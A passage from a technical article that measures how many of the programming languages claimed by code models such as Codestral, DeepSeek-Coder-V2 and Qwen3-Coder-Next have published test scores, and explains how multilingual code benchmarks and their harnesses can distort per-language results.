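3. Merge old and new names for one language, and entries that differ only in how the file is laid out.
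4. For dialects, versions and frameworks, ask whether a typical program written for one would run unchanged as the other. If it would, count them once. If not, count them separately.

Esoteric languages stay in, because people can write and run programs in them.

The first two steps reduce Qwen's list from 358 entries to 269. Merging REALbasic with Xojo, and the literate versions of Agda, CoffeeScript and Haskell with their parent languages, reduces it to 265. The fourth step would lower the total a little more, by an amount that depends on what counts as a typical program.

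The same rule has to apply to tested languages. If a developer reports a score for SQL but ran every query in PostgreSQL, the score covers PostgreSQL's dialect and not others such as Transact-SQL.

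## How much of a claimed list has been tested

Evaluation coverage is the share of a claimed list for which someone has tested the model and published a separate score. If C is the claimed list after cleaning and E is the evaluated set, then

coverage = |C ∩ E| / |C|

where C ∩ E is the set of languages in both, and the vertical bars mean "the number of languages in". A developer who claims 100 languages and publishes scores for ten of them has a coverage of 10%. The formula measures testing, not ability. A language in which the model fails every task counts as much as one in which it passes them all.

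### Counting languages or weighting them

In this formula, Python counts for no more than Zimpl, a small language for optimisation problems. A second version gives each language l a weight w(l), such as the amount of public code in it or the number of people who use it:

weighted coverage = (sum of w(l) over C ∩ E) / (sum of w(l) over C)

Unweighted and weighted coverage can differ greatly because a few languages account for most code. For example, a developer might claim to support all 646 entries in the taxonomy by Raihan and colleagues but test only the twelve with the most code. Coverage would be 12/646, or 1.9%, while coverage weighted by code would be 74.6%. If the developer instead tested only the 463 entries with the least code, coverage would be 71.7% and weighted coverage would be 1.0%.

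Plain coverage, the share of advertised languages that have a test result, is the right measure for judging the support claim. Weighted coverage describes typical work, since it gives the chance that a piece of code picked at random from the data used for the weighting is in a tested language. Someone who writes Ada doesn't need either figure and only has to know whether Ada is in the evaluated set.

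The choice of weights also matters. Public code is the easiest to count, but it leaves out companies' private code. Weighting by what a model's users request would be better, though probably only the developer has that data.

### Codestral 25.01

In January 2025 Mistral AI released Codestral 25.01, a code model it called "proficient in over 80 programming languages". ITPro's *Mistral AI just launched ‘Codestral’, its own competitor to Code Llama* had reported in 2024 that Mistral trained the first version on over 80 languages. Microsoft's model catalogue entry, *Codestral-2501*, describes the newer version as "supporting 80+ programming languages". These sources use the same total to describe training data, skill and support.

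Mistral's announcement gives HumanEval scores in seven languages for both versions:

| Language | First Codestral (May 2024) | Codestral 25.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 81.1% | 86.6% |
| JavaScript | 71.4% | 82.6% |
| TypeScript | 74.8% | 82.4% |
| C++ | 68.9% | 78.9% |
| Java | 78.5% | 72.8% |
| C# | 43.7% | 53.2% |
| Bash | 40.5% | 43.0% |
| Average | 65.6% | 71.4% |

The announcement includes several other tests, but most cover languages already in the table. The MBPP, CRUXEval, LiveCodeBench and RepoBench results are all for Python. A test of filling in missing code covers Python, Java and JavaScript. CanItEdit, a test of editing code, has a single score with no language specified. Only Spider, in which the model turns English questions into database queries, adds a language, SQL. Codestral 25.01 scored 66.5% on Spider.

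The evaluated set therefore has eight languages, and coverage is just under 10%. This figure is approximate because the announcement doesn't name the 80-odd languages, so nobody can check that all eight are among them or remove entries, such as formats, that aren't programming languages. If such entries made up a quarter of the list, as they do on Qwen's, coverage would be about 13%.

According to Mistral AI's *Codestral* (2025), Mistral released a successor to the January model at the end of July 2025. The January model's scores may not apply to the successor.

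### What an average conceals

The scores average 71.4% but range from 86.6% in Python to 43.0% in Bash. A Bash user who relied on the average would expect about seven in ten scripts to pass, but about four in ten did.

The average also hides a decline in Java. Between the two versions the average rose by 5.8 percentage points, but the Java score fell by 5.7, or about nine problems. A company that writes mostly Java would have had reason to test the new version before switching, but could not have known that from the average.

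Two models can have nearly the same average but quite different strengths. In Mistral's table, the smaller version of DeepSeek-Coder-V2 averages 65.9% and the first Codestral averages 65.6%, but Codestral leads by 13 points in Java and trails by 9 in JavaScript.

The average also depends heavily on which languages it includes. Without Bash and C#, the average for Codestral 25.01 would be 80.7%. Averages from two developers are comparable only if both used the same languages, and readers can easily miss a difference. Mistral's summary puts two averages under one heading, "Average on several languages", although one covers seven languages and the other covers three.

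Mistral at least published its scores for individual languages. The Qwen team gave its MultiPL-E average of 88.23, mentioned earlier, without such scores, and very different results could produce that average. If it covers nine languages, the model could have scored zero in one and a little over 99 in each of the others. That is very unlikely, but the average alone doesn't rule it out.

Such an average is still some evidence about the group. If it weights languages equally, fewer than a quarter of them can have scored below 50, because otherwise the rest would have to average more than 100. But it doesn't show which languages those might be, so it adds none to the evaluated set. Whoever calculated the average probably had the separate scores and could have published them in one more table.

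### DeepSeek-Coder-V2

DeepSeek-Coder-V2 dates from 2024 and is now mainly of historical interest, but its paper allows a more exact audit because DeepSeek published the whole list. Zhu and colleagues write that they extended HumanEval to "seven additional languages", then name thirteen. With Python, that makes 14, and their main table has a separate score for each:

- Python, Java, C++, C#, TypeScript, JavaScript, PHP and Bash
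- Swift, R, Julia, D, Rust and Racket

None of the paper's other coding tests adds a language. The code completion tests cover Python, Java and JavaScript, and the repair tests use Python and Java projects. The 75.3% average at the end of the main table counts Python twice because it includes a second set of Python problems. This hardly changes the average, but readers can check that only because the table also lists the individual scores.

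Of the 14 languages with scores, 13 are among the 338 on DeepSeek's list, so coverage is 3.8%. This leaves out D, which isn't on the list, and counts Bash as part of "Shell", which is a reasonable reading. Cleaning the list would raise coverage slightly, since all 13 are real programming languages and would stay. Even if cleaning removed a quarter of the entries, coverage would only reach about 5%.

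### Qwen3-Coder-Next

Qwen claims 358 languages, which cleaning reduces to 265. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* covers far more tests than Mistral's announcement does, yet most of them add nothing to the evaluated set:

| Tests | Kind of result | Language added |
|---|---|---|
| EvalPlus, CRUXEval, LiveCodeBench, SWE-bench Verified | Python only | Python |
| Spider, BIRD-SQL | SQL only | SQL |
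| SecCodeBench | 53 security tasks in Java | Java |
| MultiPL-E, FullStackBench, Aider-Polyglot, SWE-bench Multilingual, SWE-bench Pro, CWEval | Several languages combined | None |
| OJBench, Codeforces, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | No breakdown by language | None |

The report also has tests of mathematics, general knowledge and recognising security flaws, but in these the model doesn't write programs.

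Three languages out of 265 is 1.1% coverage. Counting Java is generous, because SecCodeBench weights its results by the severity of the security flaws, so its scores are weak evidence about ordinary Java. Without Java, coverage would be 0.8%.

The Qwen team clearly tested the model in more than three languages. It ran SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests repairs to existing projects, under three agent programs (the software that lets a model read files and run commands). The model scored 62.8%, 56.2% and 64.3%. Readers can see how much the agent program affects the score, but not whether the model is better at Java than at Rust. Reporting the six combined results by language would raise coverage without any new tests.

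The same report contains figures that can serve as weights. The team built 807,693 repair tasks from GitHub pull requests. Python had 25.0% of the tasks, JavaScript and TypeScript together 21.7%, Go 15.0%, Java 10.7%, Rust 9.2%, C and C++ together 4.6%, and C# 3.0%. All other languages shared the remaining 10.7%. These weights reflect real changes to software, but they are imperfect because they count only projects for which the team could build a working test environment.

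| Model | Languages claimed | Tested and on the list | Coverage | Weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral 25.01 | Over 80 | 8 (assuming Mistral counts them all) | Just under 10% | At least 60% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 338 | 13 | 3.8% | At least 69% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 265 (358 before cleaning) | 3 | 1.1% | At least 35% |

The weighted figures are minimums because the "other" tasks aren't broken down by language and C++ gets no credit, since the count combines it with C. Weighting reverses the order of the first two models. DeepSeek's unweighted coverage is less than half of Mistral's, but its tests included Rust, which accounts for nearly a tenth of the tasks.

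### Short lists and no lists

A shorter claim is much easier to back up. MiniMax, another Chinese company, describes the training system for its M2.1 model as covering "over ten languages" and names eleven. Cleaning the list would remove HTML and CSS, leaving nine. Mistral's seven-language table would cover five of those: Python, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript and C++. That is more than half of the cleaned list, while the same table would cover only a small fraction of a list of 80.

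For a model with no claimed total, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, only the evaluated set matters. OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages* introduced MultiLangBench in October 2026. In this benchmark, a model must build a database engine from scratch in each of 20 languages, and the engine must be compatible with SQLite, a widely used small database. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI reports 87.4% MultiLangBench pass rate for GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model passed an average of 87.4% of the tests.

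By the rule above, that average alone adds no language to GPT-6 Astra's evaluated set, though twenty separate results would add twenty. It also appears to measure something different from a HumanEval score. HumanEval gives no credit to a program that fails any test, but a test pass rate normally means the share of tests that a program passes, so a database engine that fails one test in eight would still score 87.5%.

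### Tests by outsiders

Zhu and colleagues extended the first Codestral's evaluated set when they used it as a comparison for their own model. They tested it in the seven languages of Mistral's table and in seven more:

| Language missing from Mistral's table | First Codestral's score |
|---|---|
| PHP | 69.6% |
| Julia | 67.9% |
| Rust | 67.3% |
| Swift | 63.3% |
| R | 49.7% |
| Racket | 37.3% |
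| D | 32.1% |

This raises the number of languages the first Codestral has been tested on from eight to 15. If all 15 are among the 80-odd languages Mistral claims, the tested share rises from about 10% to nearly 19%.

According to ITPro, Mistral said in 2024 that the model "also performs well" in more specialised languages such as Swift and Fortran. Zhu and colleagues found that it solved a little under two thirds of the Swift problems, a lower share than in the most popular languages but much higher than in D and Racket.

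*McEval* (2024) adds many more languages. It covers about 40, including Fortran, and reports Codestral's results by language. Together, the three sources show that the first Codestral has been tested on about 40 languages, close to half of those claimed. Mistral's own tables cover far fewer.

An outside test applies only to the version tested, and scores can change a lot between versions, as they did between the two Codestrals. Testers can also get different results from the same model. For the first Codestral, the scores from Mistral and from Zhu and colleagues differ by no more than about seven points in six of the seven languages both tested, but by more than 30 points in C#, a gap related to how such benchmarks are built.

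### The ceiling

No developer could cover a list of 300 languages with today's benchmarks. *Large Language Models for Multilingual Code Intelligence* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists the languages in each of twelve benchmarks. Among those that test writing code from a description, McEval covers the most languages. Excluding HTML, JSON and Markdown, it covers 38 by the survey's count, all of which are on Qwen's list. If the Qwen team ran McEval and published every score, coverage would be 38/265, or 14%.

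Running the survey's other benchmarks for writing code would add only a few languages, because they mostly cover the same ones. mHumanEval has 25 languages, of which only SQL, OCaml, MATLAB and COBOL are missing from McEval. xCodeEval adds D. That brings the total to 43 languages, or 16% of Qwen's cleaned list.

CodeTransOcean covers 45 languages, the most in the survey's table, but it tests translation. The model rewrites a working program in another language, so it doesn't have to work out a solution. Counting CodeTransOcean would add seven languages from Qwen's list, including Ada, Forth and Nim, and bring the total to 50, or 19%. The survey's table lists no benchmark for the other 215 languages. The survey describes CodeNet as a 55-language dataset but lists only six languages for it. CodeNet and benchmarks outside the survey may cover a few of the 215, but nowhere near all of them.

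Larger tasks have been tested in fewer languages. The benchmark *PolyCodeEval* (October 2026), which includes tasks as large as whole repositories, draws on 58 real projects in only five languages (Python, JavaScript, Java, Go and C++), compared with OpenAI's 20.

These limits aren't permanent. DeepSeek made its own extension of HumanEval, and OpenAI wrote a new benchmark when it wanted results in COBOL and Fortran. But *Multi-LCB* (2026), which converts competition problems from Python to other languages, used three criteria to choose languages, and one was stable installation through standard package managers. Many languages on a list of 300 would probably not meet that criterion. The limits are therefore a good reason for testing only 15% of such a list, but not for testing only 1%.

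### Whether the tested languages are the ones people use

Low coverage matters less if developers have tested the languages that most people use. Weighted coverage is far higher than plain coverage for all three models, and a developer with time to test only ten languages should start with Python and JavaScript rather than Zimpl.

That is only partly true of what these developers published, though. The twelve languages in Multi-LCB offer a rough check, because they were chosen partly for their popularity on GitHub, Stack Overflow and two published rankings. They are C++, C#, Python, Java, Rust, Go, TypeScript, JavaScript, Ruby, PHP, Kotlin and Scala. DeepSeek published scores for eight of the twelve, Mistral for six and the Qwen team for two. None of the three published a separate score for C or for Go, which had the third-largest share of Qwen's own repair tasks, although DeepSeek's table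 includes Racket and D.

Popular languages are also a poor sample of the rest of the list. When Zhu and colleagues tested the first Codestral on versions of the same problems in different languages, it averaged 70.3% in the seven that Mistral's table includes and 55.3% in the seven that the table omits. In the second group, the scores for PHP, Julia and Rust were close to the first group's average, while those for Racket and D were roughly half of it. These are fairly well-known languages, and the results may not extend to obscure ones.

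A language's popularity also differs from its importance. OpenAI's announcement cites IBM as saying that COBOL supports more than 40% of online banking systems. The Japanese version, OpenAI's *学習リソースの少ないプログラミング言語におけるコーディング能力の向上* (2026), adds that COBOL supports 95% of cash machine transactions, and that weather forecasting and nuclear safety analysis rely on Fortran. Weighting languages by their share of public code would give COBOL almost no weight, since banks don't post their systems on GitHub. OpenAI writes that it took up this work after developers and business customers reported that code models often struggle in such languages.

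Qwen and DeepSeek both list COBOL and Fortran, but neither published a score for either language. Qwen's list has 358 entries, and programmers who work in a less common language are the most likely to look through it to see whether the model can help them. For nearly all of them, the developer has published no result.

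## How benchmarks in many languages are built and where they mislead

A model's best and worst languages can swap ranks from one benchmark to another. The table gives DeepSeek-Coder-V2's pass@1 scores in five languages on three benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues tested it on HumanEval and on the same problems converted to other languages. For *McEval*, programmers wrote separate tasks in each language. *AutoCodeBench* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used language models to generate the tasks.

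| Language | HumanEval and conversions | McEval | AutoCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 90.2% | 64.0% | 29.1% |
| C# | 82.3% | 72.0% | 63.8% |
| Rust | 78.2% | 84.9% | 22.6% |
| Racket | 63.4% | 66.0% | 41.8% |
| Bash (shell) | 52.5% | 70.0% | 31.4% |

Of these five languages, Rust scores highest on McEval and lowest on AutoCodeBench, while Python scores highest on HumanEval and lowest on McEval. AutoCodeBench's harder tasks explain its lower scores but not why the languages rank in a different order. To interpret a Rust score, a reader has to know where the Rust tasks came from.

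### Converting Python tasks by rule

Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues (2022), in *MultiPL-E*, wrote 18 small translators, each of which turns Python problems into problems in one other language. They applied them to HumanEval and to MBPP, a larger and mostly easier set of Python problems. A translator doesn't have to handle whole programs, because the model being tested will write the body of the function. It converts four things:

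1. The function signature.
2. The description, where it replaces Python terms. For Perl, "dictionary" becomes "hash" and "True" becomes "1", because Perl traditionally has no separate true and false values.
3. The types of the inputs and the result, if the language requires them.
4. The unit tests, whose inputs and expected results become values in the new language.

The harness then records whether each program passed, had a syntax error or failed in some other way.

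MultiPL-E's translator for Racket is 38 lines long, while the one for Swift, which has strict rules about types, takes 479. Adding a language takes little work by the standards of benchmark building, and MultiPL-E has since grown to 24 languages. Its main strength is that every language gets nearly the same problems, so an unlucky choice of tasks can't explain a low score in Racket.

### One problem in Python and in Rust

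In HumanEval problem 136, the function takes a list of whole numbers and returns a pair: the largest negative number and the smallest positive one. If the list has no negative or no positive numbers, Python's `None` takes that place. Here are the Python signature and one of the tests:

```
def largest_smallest_integers(lst):

assert largest_smallest_integers([2, 4, 1, 3, 5, 7]) == (None, 1)
```

A Rust version that follows MultiPL-E's rules looks roughly like this:

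```
fn largest_smallest_integers(lst: Vec<i64>) -> (Option<i64>, Option<i64>) {

assert_eq!(largest_smallest_integers(vec![2, 4, 1, 3, 5, 7]), (None, Some(1)));
```

The types change what the model has to work out. `Option<i64>` means "a 64-bit whole number or nothing", so the Rust signature shows that either result may be missing, which a model working in Python has to learn from the description. The translator also has to choose a size for the numbers, although Python's whole numbers have no upper limit.

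The conversion happens to remove a trap as well. Codex got this problem wrong in Python because its program replaced an empty list with `None` and then asked for the largest item in `None`, which crashes. In Rust, asking for the largest item of an empty sequence simply gives `None`, so the obvious solution is correct:

```
(lst.iter().copied().filter(|x| *x < 0).max(),
 lst.iter().copied().filter(|x| *x > 0).min())
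```

The result is valid Rust but not what a Rust programmer would normally design. A function that only reads a list would usually borrow it (`&[i64]`), but this signature makes the function take ownership of it (`Vec<i64>`). Rust's rules about which part of a program owns a piece of data are among the hardest parts of the language to learn. Python has nothing like them, so problems converted from Python rarely test them. A high score on converted problems is good evidence that a model can write short calculations in Rust, but weak evidence that it can design a larger Rust program.

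Some languages fit the Python problems much less well than others. A Bash function can't return a list, for example, so a translator has to encode lists as text. Cassano and colleagues left out C and SQL because those languages lack natural counterparts to Python's data types. That helps explain why C, one of the most widely used languages, is missing from many published tables.

### Faults that conversion introduces

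Some problems are dropped during conversion. Cassano and colleagues dropped three of HumanEval's 164 problems for all languages, and up to five more for languages whose type systems couldn't express them. When Giagnorio and colleagues reused the remaining 161, they removed another six as too specific to Python. They ended up with 154 problems available in every language they compared. Without a common set like this, the scores for each language are based on slightly different problems.

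Small decisions by the person writing a translator also affect the scores, even when the problems stay the same. When Cassano and colleagues put the problem descriptions in multi-line instead of single-line comments, Codex's score rose by 1.9 percentage points in Racket and fell by 3.1 in PHP. Perl functions traditionally have no named inputs, so the Perl translator adds lines that name them. Without those lines, Codex scored 8 points lower.

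The converted benchmark also has no reference solutions, because the translators skip the body of the function. Anyone can check HumanEval's Python tests by running its Python solutions, but there are no Rust solutions to run against the Rust tests. If a conversion error makes a test impossible to pass, every model fails it and the language looks harder than it is.

A language model can do the conversion instead, but it is likely to be least reliable in the languages that most need new benchmarks. Giagnorio and colleagues used ChatGPT to draft their Gleam and MoonBit versions, then checked everything by hand. The draft tests needed major fixes because ChatGPT was so weak in both languages. The creator of Gleam later reviewed a random sample of 50 tasks and found no serious problems, only matters of style. Careful conversion is therefore possible, but it takes people who know the language.

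### Writing tasks for each language

For McEval, ten software developers wrote 2,007 tasks across 40 languages. Each task has a description, a reference solution, tests and a difficulty rating. At least two people worked independently on each task. Three volunteers then checked the benchmark, judged more than 90% of it correct and fixed the errors they found. Tasks written this way can cover languages that are hard to translate Python tasks into, such as C and AWK, and can use features that Python lacks.

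The drawback is that the languages no longer share the same tasks. On McEval, GPT-4o scored 82.0% in CoffeeScript and 62.0% in JavaScript. CoffeeScript is a much rarer language that people convert to JavaScript before running it, so GPT-4o probably scored higher because the CoffeeScript tasks are easier. Easier tasks may also explain why it scored 90.0% in Haskell and 76.0% in Python. McEval can show which of two models does better on its Haskell tasks, but not whether a model is better at Haskell than at Python.

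Giagnorio and colleagues found other problems when they reused McEval. McEval has only about 50 tasks per language, so each task is worth two percentage points, and fewer than ten are hard. Of the 385 hard tasks in all 40 languages, 35 had no tests. Some of these may be in HTML, JSON or Markdown, where there is no function to call, but a task without tests can't show whether an answer is correct.

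They also removed 87 duplicates (tasks that appeared in more than one language) and then any tasks too closely tied to one language, which left 227. These figures imply that only about 36 of the hard tasks were too closely tied to one language. So although people wrote the tasks language by language, most of the hard ones would work equally well in another language and test little of what is distinctive about any one language.

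McEval is also not fully independent of older benchmarks. The McEval paper describes the benchmark as not derived from HumanEval or MBPP, but one of the paper's examples, a Rust function that separates groups of nested brackets, is a HumanEval problem with the same name and description.

A benchmark can also list a language without being able to run programs in it. CodeScope covers 43 languages, but its execution engine runs only 14, so its results are evidence of working code in at most those 14.

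### Generating tasks with a model

Writing good tasks by hand is slow, so Chou and colleagues, who work at the Chinese company Tencent, automated the process in 2025:

1. They took pieces of real code from a public collection and had the model DeepSeek-V3 turn each into a self-contained program.
2. The model wrote inputs for testing the program. A sandbox ran the program on those inputs, and its outputs became the expected answers.
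3. The model wrote a problem description to match the program and the tests.
4. A weaker model, the smaller version of DeepSeek-Coder-V2, tried each problem ten times. If it succeeded every time, they discarded the problem as too easy.
5. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, looked for mismatches between the descriptions and the tests. The researchers then selected a varied set of problems from those that remained.

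This produced 3,920 problems, 184 to 200 in each of 20 languages. Only the problems in Python, C++, Java, JavaScript, Go and Shell went through the whole process. For the other 14 languages, a model translated unused problems, for example from Java to Kotlin and from C++ to Rust. AutoCodeBench's Rust tasks are therefore conversions too, made by a model instead of by fixed rules.

Running the program guarantees that the tests agree with it, but not that the program does what the description asks. Six people checked the problems in the first six languages and judged 87.6% of them valid. More than 30 models together failed to solve about 30% of the problems in those languages. If all the invalid problems were among the unsolved ones, about 40% of the problems that look hardest would be invalid. The six people didn't check the 14 translated languages, which include Racket, Elixir and Julia, so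 faults there are more likely to go unnoticed.

Filtering out easy problems causes a different distortion, because it works only if the filtering model can solve easy problems in the language concerned. The filter removed 25.1% of the problems in Python. In a language the filtering model handles poorly, it fails easy problems too, so they stay in the benchmark. Claude Opus 4, one of the strongest models at the time, scored 40.3% in Python, 68.9% in Racket and 80.3% in Elixir. Chou and colleagues suggest that the weak filter is the likely reason for the high scores in rarer languages, so these scores may not mean that the model was twice as good at Elixir as at Python.

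The filter probably isn't the whole explanation. Claude Opus 4 also scored 74.9% in C#, a popular language in which the filtering model did well on Zhu and colleagues' tests. The problems chosen for translation into C# may have been easier to begin with, but the paper doesn't settle this.

Since all the models in the process came from DeepSeek, the benchmark might also favour DeepSeek's models. Chou and colleagues tested for this by tracking five models' scores through the filtering steps, again only in the first six languages. Removing the easy problems lowered a Qwen model's score by 22.8 points and the other models' scores by 18.3 to 21.4, and the ranking of the five hardly changed. AutoCodeBench is therefore more useful for comparing models within a language than for comparing languages.

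### When the harness moves the score

Two testers can get very different scores on the same problems. The next table shows the results Mistral AI and DeepSeek reported for three models on converted HumanEval problems.

| Model | C#, Mistral | C#, DeepSeek | Java, Mistral | Java, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Codestral | 43.7% | 77.2% | 78.5% | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 49.4% | 74.1% | 73.4% | 73.4% |
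| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, smaller version | 46.8% | 76.6% | 65.2% | 76.6% |

Codestral's C# score differs by 33.5 points between the two companies' results. Within either company's results, the three models are less than six points apart. The C# scores of these models therefore depend far more on which company ran the test than on which model it tested.

The companies' C# scores probably don't differ because of the problems they used. All six scores correspond to whole numbers of correct programs out of 158. Codestral's, for example, corresponds to 69 in Mistral's table and 122 in DeepSeek's. Both companies therefore seem to have used a set of the same size and counted one program per problem. They also got the same Java score for DeepSeek-Coder 33B. Favouritism doesn't explain the C# results either, because Mistral's own model, Codestral, comes last of the three in Mistral's table and first in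 DeepSeek's.

Nobody has established the cause. Zhu and colleagues give their Python prompt and write that they used identical scripts for the models they reran. Mistral's announcement doesn't describe its harness. That harness may have extracted the function from the reply in a way that broke many C# programs, or left out lines that C# needs to use standard libraries. Either error would lower every model's C# score without affecting Java scores. That matches Mistral's table, in which all five models score at least nine points lower in C# than in C++ or Java. DeepSeek's harness may also have been too lenient, for instance because it repaired programs before compiling them.

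On McEval's C# tasks, the same three models scored 66.0%, 70.0% and 74.0%, closer to DeepSeek's figures than to Mistral's. Because the tasks are different, this makes it only somewhat more likely that Mistral's scores are too low.

On Java, Codestral leads the smaller DeepSeek-Coder-V2 by 13 points in Mistral's results but trails it by five in DeepSeek's. This discrepancy is a reason for caution when a developer tests a competitor's model.

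Mixing results from different harnesses can create a gap between models that appears in neither harness's results. The *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) lists Codestral at 43.7% in C#, alongside scores for DeepSeek's models that match DeepSeek's own. Codestral thus appears to trail DeepSeek-Coder 33B by 30 points, although it trails by six in Mistral's results and leads by three in DeepSeek's. *ExecRepoBench* (2024) repeats these figures. Both papers also give Codestral 63.3% in Java, which differs from the two other Java scores reported for it.

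Differences this large are unusual. *dQwen3.5* (2026) retested other teams' models and compared 18 results with the published ones. The median difference was about two points, but two coding results differed by roughly 13, which the paper attributes to how the original scripts generated programs or processed them afterwards. A reader who sees only the final percentage can't tell whether it is one of these exceptions.

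### A score of 3.1% in Ruby

A very low score may also come from the harness. *BatCoder* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general chat model, scored 81.7% on HumanEval in Python, 34.4% in Go and 3.1% in Ruby, or five of 161 Ruby problems. A smaller version of the model solved none of the Ruby problems. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen little Ruby in training.

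This is hard to believe of Ruby, which is among the twelve languages with the most files in Raihan and colleagues' count. In 2022 Codex already scored above 40% on the converted Ruby problems. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a related model to the chat model with extra training on code, scored 29.5% in Ruby on AutoCodeBench, compared with 19.9% in Python and 12.6% in Go. Because it is a different model, its results don't show how well the chat model can write Ruby, but they make it unlikely that the chat model can write almost none.

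The prompt format is a more plausible explanation. A MultiPL-E prompt stops after the first line of a function, and the model is supposed to continue from there. A chat model may instead explain its approach or write the whole function again inside a code block. If the harness appends this reply to the prompt unchanged, the result usually won't parse, even if the model's function is correct.

Xu and colleagues' training may have corrected this habit. In their method, the model describes existing code and then tries to rebuild it from the description. Their Ruby descriptions end with the function's first line and the next line's indentation, much like the benchmark's prompts. After this training, the Ruby score rose from 3.1% to 13.0%. Some of the gain may come from better Ruby and some from learning where to start writing.

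Other results show that format can matter this much. Yi-Large-Turbo scored 0.0% in Rust on McEval when it had to write programs from the benchmark's descriptions. It scored 52.8% in Rust on another McEval test, in which a model first describes a program and then rewrites it from its own description, so it can write working Rust programs. McEval's developers also trained a version of Qwen's CodeQwen1.5 on Python tasks alone and found that its scores improved in most other languages. They attribute this to better instruction-following, since the model already knew how to program.

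Harnesses also differ in how they handle replies they can't parse. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026), which isn't about code, examined nine programs that extract answers from models' replies and found that they handled a reply with no extractable answer in five different ways.

The 3.1% is therefore poor evidence that the model can't write Ruby. Format or extraction problems probably explain much of the low score, but this is unproven because Xu and colleagues don't publish the failed programs or count how many had syntax errors. Reading twenty of the failures would probably settle this.

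### What a benchmark has to disclose

Before a score counts as evidence about a language, readers need the following information:

- The number of tasks in that language after exclusions, and whether other languages have the same tasks. Without this, nobody can compare two languages.
- The origin of the tasks. If they are conversions, readers need to know the original language and whether a person, a set of rules or a model converted them.
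- The human checks in that language, and the share of tasks that failed them. A check of the Python tasks says little about the Racket ones.
- The number of tests per task, and confirmation that a correct solution in that language passes them in the harness. This would expose missing tests, faulty conversions and many broken compiler set-ups.
- Any filter for difficulty, the model that applied it and the share of tasks it removed in each language.
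- The exact prompt and the rule for extracting code from the reply. Chou and colleagues publish their instruction to the model, which asks for a single code block without tests or examples of use.
- The version of the compiler or interpreter, the available libraries and the time limit.
- The number of programs per task and how the model chose its tokens. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) gives both: 50 programs per problem, with a little randomness.
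- A count of failures by type: no code found, code that didn't compile, wrong output and time-outs.

The last item takes little work because many harnesses already record most of it, and it is especially useful when a score looks odd. For example, if most of Codestral's failures in Mistral's C# test were compilation errors, the next step would be to check the harness, whereas mostly wrong outputs would make it more likely that the low score reflects the model.

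## What scores by language show, and what they say about untested languages

*Multi-LCB* compares models' scores on the same tasks in twelve widely used languages. Giagnorio and colleagues make the same comparison in nine languages, including two that barely existed when the tested models were trained.

### The same contest problems in twelve languages

*Multi-LCB* takes its problems from LiveCodeBench, a Python benchmark that collects problems from the programming-contest websites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and records when each problem appeared. Testers can use these dates to restrict a test to problems newer than a model's training data.

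MultiPL-E has to translate function signatures and tests for every new language. Multi-LCB avoids this by having the model write a whole program, in any language, that reads its input as text and prints its answer as text. For example, a Python test might check that `binomial_coeff(5, 2)` equals 10. In the converted test, the harness gives the program the line `5 2` and checks that it prints `10`, which works equally well for Kotlin or PHP. Most problems from AtCoder and Codeforces already had this form, so only the LeetCode problems needed converting. Multi-LCB's developers read about 500 tasks and found none that favoured a particular language because of its features.

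The format requires programs to read and convert input, which takes more code in Java, C# and Go than in Python, and the developers saw far more crashes in those three languages. Part of a score gap between languages may therefore come from handling input rather than solving the problem.

The developers tested 24 open models, counting two of them twice because they ran at two levels of reasoning effort. The problems dated from February to May 2025, and each score is an average over ten runs. Here are five of the models, with six of the twelve languages:

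| Model | Python | C++ | Java | Ruby | Rust | Scala | Average of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (medium effort) | 71.1% | 72.3% | 70.4% | 70.2% | 70.5% | 54.1% | 67.8% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 74.0% | 75.8% | 73.9% | 49.4% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 66.3% | 68.0% | 67.8% | 62.4% | 63.1% | 62.3% | 63.1% |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 22.1% | 23.4% | 26.0% | 21.6% | 21.8% | 21.8% | 23.0% |
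| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 64.4% | 44.2% | 40.8% | 18.3% | 2.8% | 6.0% | 22.7% |

The last two models have almost the same average. Seed-Coder's scores are low but similar across languages, while Nvidia's Nemotron model solves nearly two thirds of the problems in Python and almost none in Rust.

Strong models can be uneven across languages too. Qwen3-235B leads GPT-OSS-120B by three points in Python but trails it by 23 in Rust. The Python gap could be chance, since scores typically varied by two to four points between runs. A team that chose a model for Rust work from Python scores alone could easily have picked the weaker one.

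The developers call this pattern Python overfitting and observe that it is strongest in models not explicitly trained in many languages. The method for solving a contest problem is the same in every language, so Nemotron's Python score shows that it can find the method. It fails at some later step in Rust, which has a strict compiler.

A few of the scores probably reflect the harness. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 28.8% in TypeScript but 6.3% in JavaScript, although TypeScript is essentially JavaScript with added types, and a model that can write one can write the other. The harness ran TypeScript in Deno and JavaScript in Node.js, so the model's programs may have read their input in a way that failed in Node.js. Scala had the lowest average of the twelve languages, which the developers attribute to factors such as harder compilation and a smaller ecosystem. But the paper's appendix lists the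 Scala version as 2.11.8, from 2016, so a program that used newer features would have failed even if it was correct.

### Whether leaked answers favour Python

*Multi-LCB* also reports "language-specific contamination", but its evidence for this is weak. The ten best models scored higher on older problems, and their scores dropped in steps around their training cutoff dates. That suggests contamination, but the main chart averages all twelve languages, so it can't show whether contamination differs between them. An appendix charts each language separately, but the developers describe the decline there as universal and add that newer problems may be harder.

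If Python solutions had leaked and helped only in Python, Python scores should have fallen the most on recent problems. As a rough check, the published tables show that Qwen3-235B Thinking scored lower on recent problems than on the full set of 1,055 by 11.6 points in Python, 11.1 in Rust and 15.6 in Ruby, so Python doesn't stand out. A model that has memorised a method from a Python solution may also be able to use it in Ruby, in which case contamination would raise scores in many languages at once. It is still plausible that leaked answers widen the gap between Python and other languages, but these results don't support it.

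### From 21.5 million projects to 400

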